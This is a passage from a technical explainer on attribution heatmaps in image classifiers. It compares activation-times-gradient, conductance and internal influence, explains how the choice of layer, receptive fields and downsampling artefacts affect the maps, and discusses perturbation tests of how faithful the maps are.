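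The other reason is that activation times gradient can overshoot the score. If the score is $\max(y-1,0)$, then at $y=1.1$ it is only 0.1, but activation times gradient is 1.1. Conductance from a zero baseline is 0.1. The paper's own version of the example puts $y$ just below 1, where the gradient is zero and no overshoot occurs. In the full-gradient decomposition, the bias attribution is −1, which brings the total to 0.1, so the overshoot is an error only if you read the activity attributions without the bias attributions.

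Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the methods on whole channels of an Inception network. For 100 ImageNet photographs, they removed the ten highest-ranked channels one at a time and correlated the loss in class score with the attribution.

| Method | Correlation with the loss |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

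Conductance came second in this test. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours activation times gradient, because removing one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient. The objection is fair, but it also means that activation times gradient is the better guide to what removing a channel would do.

In a second test, they used each method to select the channels most typical of a class and trained a simple classifier on those channels alone. With five channels, the classifier labeled 69% of pictures correctly when the channels were selected using conductance and 57% when they were selected using activation times gradient. With 20 channels, the gap was about three percentage points. Each of the four tasks had only five classes with about 20 test pictures per class, so the smaller gap could be due to chance.

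Conductance can be computed for a whole layer together, although it seems to need a separate backward pass for every hidden unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their removal test to 100 pictures because the computation scaled badly. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) then showed that total conductance is equivalent to a form of integrated gradients along a path. A program can move from the baseline to the picture in small steps, using one backward pass per step for the whole layer and multiplying the change in each unit's activation by the gradient at that point.

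### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, do not want scores that sum to anything. Their measure, internal influence, is the average gradient with respect to a hidden unit over a chosen set of pictures:

$$\chi_k=\int\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k}\,P(x)\,dx$$

The distribution $P$ can be a single picture, all pictures of a class, or the line from a baseline to a picture. The quantity $f$ can also be chosen, for example as the difference between two class scores. For the worked input, internal influence is the plain gradient, (6, −3). Its entries sum to 3, which matches the activity total only by coincidence. With $x_2=0.9$, the activity total is 3.9, but the gradients still sum to 3.

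Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If a unit computes $-x$ and the network outputs its value, an input of 1 gives an output of −1, but the gradient of the output with respect to the unit is +1. The objection does not apply to ReLU activations, which are never negative, so the gradient and its product with the activation cannot have opposite signs.

Leino and colleagues reject the objection's premise that scores must sum to the change in the output, a property called completeness. They separate attribution, the amount of the output that belongs to a unit, from influence, the sensitivity of the output to the unit. They add that even attribution need not always satisfy completeness. In game theory, two well-known measures of a voter's power differ in whether they satisfy it, and which one is appropriate depends on how independently the voters decide.

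To test influence, they kept only the most influential units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 for each of five randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and turned the rest off. For one class, chainsaws, the reduced network recognised 71% of the images, compared with 14% for the full network and 21% when units were chosen by activation. Choosing by influence beat choosing by activation in all five classes and produced no false alarms. They also examined why the network scored "sports car" higher than "convertible". The most influential channel in a middle layer responded to the car's hard top, which seems a sensible explanation.

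### Breaking contributions into modes

All these methods score one unit or channel at a time. A ResNet-50 block has up to 2,048 channels, and that many separate scores are hard to interpret. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* instead looks for groups of channels that act together.

For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, the method computes how much each hidden unit at the outputs of selected ResNet-50 blocks contributes to the highest class score. By default, it integrates along the line from a baseline in ten steps. The paper traces this formula to a 2019 study of the retina, but it is the same as total conductance. The method then sums each channel's contributions over positions, which gives one list of numbers per picture. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few learned patterns, rewrites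 each list as a combination of patterns, or modes, each of which is a weighted group of channels.

Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every depth, and their concentration increased towards the output. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions also strongly lowered it at others. This link weakened deeper in the network, where channels pushed the score more consistently in one direction. Summing an early-layer channel's contributions over positions can therefore hide large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel.

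The autoencoder's reconstructions explained 85% of the variance in the contributions on average. Its modes matched ImageNet classes better than single channels did, although it was trained without class labels. In the middle layers, they also matched classes better than modes built from activations did. The paper then used the modes to control the network. With 2% of a layer's channels removed, all from the two modes that best matched "black widow", the network rarely recognised that spider, but its accuracy on other classes barely changed. When only a mode's channels were kept, the network could recognise little besides that class. Producing the same effect with modes built from activations took more channels.

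This is good evidence that contributions are a better starting point than activations, as Dhamdhere and colleagues and Leino and colleagues had also found. It is weaker evidence about which contribution method to use, because the paper reports similarly sparse maps for activation times gradient and for the integral but does not compare how well their modes control the network. The integral took 4.1 hours, compared with 1.3 for a variant of activation times gradient. The modes also use only positive contributions, so they leave out groups of channels that suppress a class.

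The method worked less well on a vision transformer. Removing a whole attention or fully connected layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the skip connection carries information around the removed layer.

### One sum, many attributions

The methods disagree even about two hidden units. Only the first two rows of this table come from different methods with identical results.

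| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Where the biases go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9 | −6 | 3 | into separate terms |
| Basic relevance rule | 9 | −6 | 3 | into shares that stay behind |
| Conductance from (0, 0) | 6 | −6 | 0 | into the baseline's score |
| Positive-only relevance | 5 | 0 | 5 | into the units' shares |
| Internal influence | 6 | −3 | 3 | nowhere |

The methods disagree partly because they divide different totals. Activation times gradient divides the score minus the later bias totals, conductance divides the change in score from a baseline, and the positive-only rule divides the whole score. Methods can still disagree when they divide the same total.

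Suppose we divide the 3 points that the first hidden layer adds to the later biases between $h_1$ and $h_2$. With both hidden units at zero, the score is 2. Restoring $h_1$ first raises it to 11, and restoring $h_2$ then lowers it to 5, so the shares are (9, −6). In the opposite order, $h_2$ first lowers the score from 2 to 0, and $h_1$ then raises it to 5, so the shares are (5, −2). The Shapley value, a standard way to share gains in game theory, averages the two orders and gives (7, −4). All three divisions sum to 3 and come from running the same network.

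Once the baseline is also fixed, the path still has to be chosen. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* describes two ways to extend integrated gradients to a hidden layer. The path can be a straight line between the two images, as in conductance, or between the two sets of hidden activations. Take $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$ with $h_1=x$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-3)$, and let $x$ go from 0 to 2. The score is zero at both ends. Along the line between the inputs, it rises to 1 and falls back to 0, and the attributions are 1.5 for $h_1$ and −1.5 for $h_2$. Along the line between the activations, $h_2$ is larger than $h_1$ everywhere after the start, so the score stays at zero and both attributions are zero.

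Further axioms can narrow the choice, but choosing those axioms already determines the result. Leino and colleagues prove that internal influence is the only measure that satisfies their axioms. One of these requires an input's influence in a linear model to equal its coefficient, which rules out activation times gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues require the scores to add up, which rules out internal influence. They call their definition mathematically natural but do not claim it is the only possible one.

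An exact sum therefore does not single out one attribution, either in a hidden layer or at the pixels. The choice between maps depends on what the user wants to know. Activation times gradient suits questions about the score of this picture, and conductance suits questions about a change from a baseline. To find out what happens without a unit, the user can remove it. In the worked network, removing $h_1$ lowers the score by 5 points and removing $h_2$ raises it by 6, and these effects do not add up to any of the totals above.

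## What early, middle and late layers show

A map at a hidden layer explains only the part of the network above that layer. Rebuffi and colleagues write a network as a chain of functions, and two links are enough here. The first, $q$, turns the photograph into the activations of layer $l$. The second, $t_c$, turns those activations into the class score:

$$h^l=q(x),\qquad f_c=t_c(h^l)$$

A map at layer $l$ depends on the activations and the gradient of $t_c$, so it shows which detected features the network used, but not how the network detected them.

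In the small worked network, suppose we replace $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+0.5)$ with $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+0.5)$. For the input (2, 1), $h_1$ is still 1.5, so the score is still 5 and the map of the first hidden layer is still 9 for $h_1$ and −6 for $h_2$, but the input attributions change from 6 and −9 to −6 and 3. Similarly, a late map of the gazelle could show that the network relied on a unit that usually responds to horns, but not whether the unit responded to the horns or to the dry grass behind them.

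The network also uses only some of what it detects. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* found that contributions in ResNet-50 were concentrated in fewer channels and positions than activations were.

A map from an early layer covers more of the computation than one from a late layer, but biases can flip its sign, and it has other problems that late maps avoid. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that the choice of layer made a large difference for every attribution method it tested.

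### Smaller grids and wider windows

The most visible change with depth is the loss of detail. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) maps the regions of a training photograph that influenced the prediction for a test photograph. In its example, the maps became smoother in deeper layers, as one would expect from enlarging smaller grids, but they stayed on the object until the last convolutional layer, where they focused less on it and spread over more of the picture.

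Meanwhile, each cell depends on a larger part of the photograph. This region is the unit's receptive field. If the cells of one layer are $j$ pixels apart and have receptive fields $r$ pixels wide, a convolution with a $k\times k$ window produces receptive fields of width

$$r'=r+(k-1)\,j$$

Each halving of the grid doubles $j$, so later convolutions widen the receptive field faster. The table gives the widths for the last layer or block on each grid, assuming that ResNet-50 halves its grids in the first 1×1 convolution of a block.

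| Grid | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 5 pixels | photograph only |
| 112×112 | 14 | 7 |
| 56×56 | 40 | 35 |
| 28×28 | 92 | 99 |
| 14×14 | 196 | 291 |
| 7×7 | no convolution | 483 |

The photograph is 224 pixels wide, and in ResNet-50 the receptive field of every cell in the last grid covers all of it. Any of the 49 values can therefore depend on any pixel, but a heatmap displays each value over a square only 32 pixels wide.

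### When a cell does not match its pixels

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says class activation maps assume, among other things, that each position in the feature grid holds information about the pixels at the same position. One reason to expect this in a convolutional network is that a cell's receptive field shifts with the cell's position in the grid. If the object moves 32 pixels to the right, its pattern in the last grid of ResNet-50 moves about one cell to the right, at least away from the borders.

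The second reason is that central pixels usually have more influence than those at the edge of the field. Take two one-dimensional convolutions, each three cells wide with equal weights. The five pixels in the combined window reach the output by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes, so the middle pixel has three times the influence of the pixels at either end. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) cites earlier measurements in which the influence of pixels in a trained network fell off roughly like a bell curve. It therefore spreads each cell's value over the photograph in a bell curve of the measured width. The usual bilinear enlargement blends the values of neighbouring cells in a way that does not depend on how many pixels each cell responds to.

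Neither reason is a guarantee, and the textbook gives DeepLab as a counterexample. DeepLab labels every pixel and uses convolutions with gaps between the positions they read. Its class activation maps have a checkerboard pattern even when the object is in one place, because the maps take on the shape of the receptive fields.

In trained networks, a grid cell can also depend on pixels outside the matching part of the picture. *FAME* (2026) estimates which pixels drive each cell of a 7×7 grid. In a face recognition network with 34 layers, each cell depended on a fairly fixed area near its own location. In versions with 50 and 101 layers, these areas grew and moved, and the cells in the top rows used information from the middle of the face. An enlarged map would therefore mark the forehead when the evidence came from the nose or eyes. These estimates are only as reliable as *FAME*'s own attribution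 method, but they agree with the earlier finding that an enlarged HiResCAM map was blank over parts of the picture that the network did use.

One remedy is to train the network so that the assumption holds. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) does this for networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with learned examples. During training, each picture passes through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked. The training rewards similar activations in the two passes. This helps when designing a network, but it can't fix the maps of one already in use.

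The matching assumption is safest in early layers, where the receptive fields are small.

### Tokens in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, even the first attention layer lets every token use information from every other token, so no layer has a small receptive field. Researchers often treat the tokens as a grid anyway. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the usual procedure for the standard ViT-B/16 model. The procedure discards the class token, an extra token that collects information for the classification, then arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14×14 grid and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

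*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) tested how local these tokens are by hiding the object in each picture and measuring the background's activation, which fell by 52.4 to 53.4 points in transformer-based models. A bright background token can therefore reflect an object elsewhere in the picture.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to late attention blocks and got maps that mostly seemed unrelated to the image. It attributes this mainly to the weak link between tokens and image patches, which is plausible. But it exaggerates the contrast with convolutional networks when it says that the pixels behind one activation can be at most 7 apart, which is true of a single convolution but not of a deep stack.

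Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over positions could also have contributed. If the classifier uses only the class token, the other tokens no longer affect the score after the last block and their gradient is zero, so a gradient map has to come from an earlier point. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares the possible points and warns that tokens taken after further normalisation and mixing may match their patches less well than earlier ones. The deepest layer is therefore a poor default for locating evidence in a transformer.

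### Sensitivity to the class

One clear advantage of late layers is that their features differ more from class to class. Rebuffi and colleagues measured this in two ways. First, they measured feature spread by combining each channel's activations over all positions, giving one list of numbers per picture, and computing how far these lists lay from their average over many pictures. If the lists hardly differ, the features cannot be used to distinguish the classes. Second, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and recorded its accuracy.

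Feature spread and the accuracy of the linear classifiers generally rose with depth in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The exception was VGG-16's feature spread, which fell in the last two layers while accuracy kept rising. Rebuffi and colleagues consider accuracy more reliable because spread depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 would raise the spread tenfold without changing any prediction.

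Both measures describe $q$, the part of the network that computes the features. They do not rule out a class-specific map at an early layer, because the gradient can still vary with class and position. Grad-CAM discards the variation across positions when it averages the gradient, so it depends on the activations to separate one class from another.

Suppose an early channel responds to fur, with an activation of 2 at three positions on a cat and at one position on a dog. The gradient of the "tiger cat" score is 1 at the positions on the cat and −1 at the position on the dog.

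| | Cat | Cat | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exact map | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exact map separates the cat from the dog. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient, which is 0.5, so it highlights the dog as strongly as the cat. In a late layer, different channels respond to cats and dogs, so averaging the gradient distorts the map less.

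Rebuffi and colleagues confirmed the failure with the pointing game, a localisation test on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. For each class in a photograph, the map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of it. A case is difficult if the object covers less than a quarter of the photograph and another class is also present. Because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, always pointing at the centre scores 69.6% overall and 42.4% on the difficult cases. Grad-CAM did worse than this baseline at most layers of ResNet-50. It did best at the last layer, where it scored 90.3% overall and 82.3% on the difficult cases.

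The failure is less sharp in VGG-16. In *NormGrad*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019) made maps at the end of each of the network's five groups of convolutional layers, and Grad-CAM's maps were meaningful at the last two. In their later paper, they judged only the last to be meaningful. Both judgements come from looking at pictures of a cat and a dog, so the difference is probably a matter of taste.

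Studies that compare layers using Grad-CAM also have this problem. Muşat and Andonie (2021), in *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning*, computed Grad-CAM maps at every layer and measured their spatial entropy, which is low when the values of neighbouring pixels are predictable. They interpret a fall in entropy between layers as the network combining simple signs into more complex ones. The fall may partly reflect Grad-CAM's unreliable maps of early layers, and a map enlarged from a coarse grid is smooth in any case.

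Another check compares a photograph's maps for its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Rebuffi and colleagues computed the correlation between the two maps at several depths of VGG-16. The correlation was close to 1 at every layer for excitation backprop and for guided backprop, which keeps only positive gradients at each ReLU. These methods' maps barely depended on the class, so choosing a late layer doesn't guarantee a class-specific map.

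The exact map and Grad-CAM had negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues regard zero correlation as ideal and attribute the negative values to opposing relationships that the network has learned between classes. The choice of gradient may also contribute. The gradient of the highest class's score appears in the training-loss gradients for both the highest and lowest classes, but with opposite signs. If they used the loss gradient, as in their formulas, this sign difference caused some of the negative correlation.

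They also propose making any of these methods more sensitive to the class by taking one small training step towards that class before computing the map. This moved the correlations closer to zero for nearly all methods, but it requires one more forward and backward pass.

### Patterns from downsampling

ResNet-50 halves most of its grids with strided convolutions, which move their window two cells at a time, so different cells are multiplied by different weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on a 16×16 image of ones, using a 2×2 window that has weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else, a regular pattern unrelated to the image's content.

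A 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 reads only one cell in four, so only a quarter of the cells receive a gradient. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes this effect in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. If both the main path and the skip path of a block begin with such a convolution, the exact map just before the block is zero in three quarters of its cells.

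Grabska-Barwińska found signs of these patterns by removing pixels from one picture in the order given by another picture's map, least important first. She recorded how much of the image signal she could remove before the prediction changed. Such a map contains no information about the picture, so a low value means that the pattern itself disturbs the network. In VGG-16, the value was about 10% for all layers. In ResNet-50, it dropped at the last layer before each reduction in grid size, except at layer 1, which is followed by max-pooling.

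She suspects that strided convolutions without pooling cause the drops and recommends max-pooling for networks that people need to interpret. The two networks also differ in depth, skip connections and normalisation, but the exception at layer 1 supports her explanation.

Max-pooling also produces artefacts, because a 2×2 window passes the gradient to only one cell in four. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) finds that fine-grained noise in the gradients increases towards the input, and suggests that max-pooling contributes to it by adding a checkerboard pattern. Average pooling reduced the noise. For activation times gradient, max-pooling may still be less of a problem than strided convolution, because it keeps the gradient for the cells that respond most strongly in this photograph, while a strided convolution selects cells only by position.

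### Smoothing the gradient

Herdt and colleagues tested three ways to remove the checkerboard. The first trains a surrogate network that replaces every strided convolution except the first with two ordinary 3×3 convolutions and a bilinear reduction between them. Each replacement learns to reproduce the original layer's output, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The second changes only the backward pass, averaging four copies of the gradient shifted by zero or one cell in each direction. The third averages four shifted forward passes instead, so it also changes the predictions.

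| Method | Accuracy of ResNet-34 | Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Reduction in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 73.29% | 76.15% | none |
| Surrogate | 73.12% | 76.05% | 10.5% |
| Shifted gradients | unchanged | unchanged | 13.9% |
| Shifted forward passes | 53.25% | 73.00% | 17.2% |

The noise figures are for DeepLIFT maps, averaged over the layers of four networks. They measure total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring cells, adjusted for the map's scale. Real edges also raise total variation, so a lower value alone doesn't prove that a map is better.

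A smoother map can be less faithful to the original network. On the ImageNet networks, Herdt and colleagues compared the surrogate's hidden-layer maps with the original's using two perturbation tests. The surrogate did 2.1% better when they restored the important pixels to a blurred picture, but 11.8% worse when they deleted the important pixels (their conclusion gives 11.4%). They suspect that the original network relies on some pixels more than others because of its strided convolutions, while the surrogate relies on them more evenly. If so, the checkerboard accurately shows how the original network relies on its input pixels, though it makes it harder to see which part of the photograph mattered.

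The surrogate's predictions also differ slightly from the original network's. The surrogate's exact map and the attributions of the later biases add up to its class score, whereas with shifted gradients the same sum need not match any score. Herdt and colleagues recommend trying shifted gradients first, since they need no training, and training a surrogate only if the hidden-layer maps prove useful.

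### Cells, tissue and tumours

The most persuasive argument for middle layers comes from Herdt and colleagues' pathology images. One network uses a ResNet-34 to compute features and marks tumours in pictures of stained tissue 1,536 pixels wide. The group made DeepLIFT maps for one such picture at five depths in the network.

| Depth | What the map highlights |
|---|---|
| Input | edges and noise |
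| Layer group 1 | individual cell nuclei |
| Layer groups 2 and 3 | structures formed by the nuclei |
| Layer group 4 | the whole tumour |

A pathologist learns nothing new from the last layer's map, because the network's output already marks the tumour. The input map has the finest resolution but does not show which structures the network used. Only the maps from the layers in between show which cells support the prediction. In a second network, a ResNet-18 that detects tumours in breast cancer patients' lymph nodes, the maps from the first group of layers outlined the nuclei and those from the second group filled them in.

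Herdt and colleagues acknowledge that placing these maps over the picture assumes that hidden activations are local. The assumption is reasonable for the first group of the ResNet-34, where the receptive fields are 59 pixels wide, but by the fourth group they are 899 pixels wide, more than half the width of the picture. The maps are examples, and the paper does not test whether they help pathologists understand the network better.

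Such a progression is also easier to see in images of tissue, where small structures repeat, than in a photograph of a single animal.

### Edges in the bias maps

In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the bias map was brightest around the edges of the gazelle photograph. This is another artefact, which Grabska-Barwińska reports without giving a cause. The activity map at the same layer uses the same gradients but focuses on the gazelle, so the gradients may be strong at the edges but multiplied by small activations in the activity map.

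Zero padding may contribute to the effect. Convolutional networks usually surround each grid with zeros so that the window can reach the border, and units near the border respond partly to these zeros. *Mind the Pad* (2020) fed 20 random inputs to a ResNet-18 and averaged the activations at each layer. Lines appeared along the borders, and they grew stronger and less symmetric with depth. Padding with a mirror image of the grid reduced them. The experiment measured activations rather than gradients, so it does not establish whether padding caused the effect in VGG-16. It is still a reason to distrust bright borders in late maps.

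### Named concepts at different depths

A heatmap marks a region but doesn't show what the network recognised there. Overlapping features, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are especially hard to separate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues for using attributions from deep layers in this case, because different channels tend to capture different concepts there. Its method groups photographs by these attributions to find the distinct strategies a network uses. The study's claim that only attributions at the input or in the first few layers make meaningful heatmaps is too strong, because late maps locate objects well, but a single heatmap does lose the separation between channels.

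De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, let the user name a concept, such as "striped", and supply example pictures, between 30 and 200 per concept for the ImageNet networks. At the chosen layer, they subtract the average activations for random pictures from those for the examples, and average the result over positions. This gives each channel $k$ a weight $p_k$ for the concept. The concept map is

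$$M_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k\,h_{ijk}\Big)$$

The formula contains no gradient, so the map depends only on $q$. It shows where the network detected stripes, whether or not it used them. A concept map could therefore correctly highlight the lower part of the picture even in the earlier network, which could not use that part.

A second number, the concept attribution, measures the concept's influence on the class score. De Santis and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the layer's activations, starting from an all-zero baseline, and keep only the positive values. They then weight the channels by $p_k$ and the positions by the concept map. The concept map shows where the network up to this layer detects the concept, while the attribution measures how much the rest of the network uses it.

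De Santis and colleagues applied this method to the last seven layers of several networks. The concept "car" was hard to recognise in the earlier of these layers, while the map for "pews" in a church was more detailed there than in later ones. The attributions generally rose towards the output, but "dimples" and "spherical" had more influence for the class "golf ball" in earlier layers of some networks. In a network trained to classify celebrities as male or female, "lipstick" and "beard" already separated the classes in earlier layers, which the researchers think may be because the task is simpler.

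The method can also explain mistakes. One network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the normalised score. A heatmap from a late layer would have highlighted the ox without showing why the network misclassified it.

De Santis and colleagues rescale the positive attributions at every layer so that they sum to 1 for the class that gained most over the baseline. The rise in attribution with depth therefore means that the concept's channels hold a larger share of the positive evidence, which could happen even if their contribution to the raw score did not increase.

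The main check used pictures of taxis, zebras and cucumbers with coloured letter tags. Networks that had learned to rely on the tags were less accurate on wrongly tagged pictures, and the attributions for tags and objects mostly followed the accuracy. The check covered only the last convolutional layer, so it supports the method there but does not test the comparison between layers.

The weights learned for a concept may also respond to something other than that concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifiers trained to detect "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because visible sky indicates an outdoor photograph. Averaging over positions, as De Santis and colleagues do, reduced this. The risk is greatest in layers that do not yet represent the concept. If a layer barely represents cars, weights learned from pictures of cars probably respond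 to roads or shiny surfaces, so we can learn little about cars from that layer's attribution for "car".

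## Measuring which layer gives the most faithful map

A heatmap is faithful if it marks the parts of the image the network used to compute the class score. A map can look convincing without being faithful, so the tidy maps of late layers and the detailed maps of middle layers both need testing. Perturbation tests measure how the output changes when pixels are altered, while localisation tests check whether the highlighted area falls on the object. Researchers have used both to rank layers, but either can favour a layer for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

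### No answer key

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph. A person can outline the gazelle, but the network may have relied on the dry grass. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them learns to rely on the cross, so a faithful heatmap marks the cross, even though most users would call it a bad heatmap.

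Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues describe a similar case in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), for which they trained a VGG-16 to detect objects. In one photograph of a train, the heatmap highlighted the rails. In another photograph, the network wrongly detected a train, and the heatmap highlighted lines that looked like rails. Together, the heatmaps suggest that the network may have made this mistake because it relies on rails to detect trains. But a test that compares heatmaps with an outline of the train would give the first one a lower score.

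Perturbation tests need no outlines. The usual version masks pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and tracks the class score, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. But a photograph with many masked pixels looks like nothing in the training data. Grabska-Barwińska points out that removing scattered pixels creates sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, which tend to ruin the classification wherever they occur. A random map can therefore also make the score fall quickly.

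Some tests give good scores to heatmaps with no content. Average Drop, a popular measure, multiplies the picture by the heatmap and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A heatmap of ones leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a heatmap with the value 0.5 everywhere except one pixel at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, it scored about as well as real heatmaps.

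### A map borrowed from another picture

Grabska-Barwińska's solution is to measure how much damage a map of the same kind does when it has nothing to do with the picture. For a picture $x$ and its saliency map $s$, the test has five steps:

1. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture and rank the pixels.
2. Remove pixels, starting with the least important, until the network's top class changes. Call the remaining picture $x_s$.
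3. Record the share of the signal removed.
4. Repeat with a map $\xi$ that the same method produced for a different picture.
5. Subtract the second result from the first.

The share of signal removed is

$$e(x,s)=1-\frac{\|x_s\|}{\|x\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. Writing $-s$ for removal from the least important pixel upward, the two measures are

$$e_-=e(x,-s),\qquad \delta e_-=e(x,-s)-e(x,-\xi)$$

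An image of three pixels with values 6, 3 and 2 has length $\|x\|=7$. If the prediction holds until the 3 and the 2 have become zero, the remaining length is 6 and $e_-$ is 1/7, or about 14%. Two thirds of the pixels are gone, but $e_-$ is small because it measures the loss in length rather than the number of pixels removed.

A faithful map ranks the pixels that the network doesn't need lowest, so a lot of signal can be removed before the prediction changes. If 30% can be removed using the picture's own map and 20% using the borrowed map, $\delta e_-$ is 10 percentage points. The borrowed map has the same smoothness, range of values and grid artefacts, but contains no information about this picture. Grabska-Barwińska compares methods picture by picture because the amounts vary widely with the size of the object.

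Her supplement shows why the subtraction is necessary. In VGG-16, when she removed the most important pixels first, the prediction changed after about 4% of the signal had gone, whichever map she used, even plain gradients. When she removed the least important pixels first, it changed after 20% to 40% had gone, and the maps ranked differently. After she subtracted the results for borrowed maps, the two rankings largely agreed. The difference from borrowed maps was larger when the least important pixels went first. For one VGG-16 map, a sum over layers, the prediction then changed after 15% more signal had gone than with borrowed maps, compared with only 8% less when the most important pixels went first.

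### Single layers in VGG-16 and ResNet-50

In VGG-16, Grabska-Barwińska compared the map of hidden activity attributions with the map of bias attributions at each layer, using absolute values in both. The activity map was more accurate at every layer. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean consistently to one side, gave p-values from below $10^{-5}$ at layer 3 to below $10^{-130}$ at the last layer. Such small p-values mean that the advantage is consistent over many pictures, but they don't measure how large it is.

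The last layer's result is probably partly due to the bright borders in its bias map. If those borders appear in most pictures, a bias map borrowed from another picture looks much like the picture's own, and subtracting one from the other leaves little. The result is fair to the bias map, because such a map contains little information specific to any one picture. The activity map is the better choice of the two, and it is also easier to compute in a network with batch normalisation.

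At the input of VGG-16, gradient times input did worse than the absolute gradient summed over the three colours. The test itself may contribute to this, because multiplying by the pixel value puts pixels with small values at the bottom of the ranking, and removing them takes away little signal. A borrowed map has no such link to the picture's pixel values, so the comparison is not clean. However, gradient times input also always ignores a patch of the mean colour, which is reason enough to expect the same result.

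In ResNet-50, the best single-layer maps came from the top two layers, and the penultimate layer appeared to be the most accurate. These maps allowed about 10% more of the image to be removed than borrowed maps did, while plain gradients allowed about 2% more. Explaining the last layer, as is usual, is therefore close to the best choice for ResNet-50 on this test.

The results depend heavily on how the program enlarges the maps. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 provides 196 values for 50,176 pixels, so the enlargement supplies over 99% of the pixel values. When Grabska-Barwińska switched from bilinear interpolation to what she calls linear resizing, the effects in VGG-16 halved, and every layer's map became less accurate than plain gradients. Activity maps still beat bias maps at every layer except 11, so that advantage is fairly robust, but whether hidden layers beat input gradients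 depends on the resizing method.

### What the subtraction leaves in

Smooth maps disturb the network less than rough ones, even when they belong to a different picture. Grabska-Barwińska found this when she summed maps from several layers, which made them smoother and allowed more signal to be removed. A map enlarged from a 7×7 grid is also smooth. She prefers maps that do well on both $e_-$ and $\delta e_-$, but smoothness improves a map's $e_-$ score without being evidence of what the network used.

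Subtraction doesn't entirely remove the problem. If a rough pattern changes the prediction after 3% of the signal is gone, regardless of the image, a map with that pattern has little room to do better than a borrowed one, even if its ranking is excellent. The ResNet-50 maps just before each strided reduction have such patterns, so their low scores may reflect the downsampling rather than a lack of information in those layers.

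The test is also biased in the other direction. Subjects tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a map borrowed from one animal often covers much of another, and the test gives credit only for the difference. Coarse maps of centred objects resemble each other most, so this bias should lower the scores of late layers. The top layers of ResNet-50 still scored best, which makes their result more convincing.

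Other researchers use a random order as the control. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used one on 200 photographs of hand signs. It measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence as pixels were deleted, where a smaller area means confidence fell faster. The area was 0.081 for deletion in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 for random deletion. Grad-CAM's ranking therefore beat a random one, but a random order is a weaker control than a borrowed map because it normally lacks the smoothness and shape of a heatmap.

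The same paper found that Grad-CAM++, whose maps fit tightly around the fingers, did worse than Grad-CAM, whose maps cover the whole hand and some of the background. When only the Grad-CAM++ region remained visible, confidence fell by 97.4%. The paper concludes that the network needs the context. That may be true, but a few fingers on a blank background are also an unusual picture, and a broader map leaves more of the image visible. The broad maps that late layers produce will therefore tend to score better on this kind of test.

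### Four photographs in a grid

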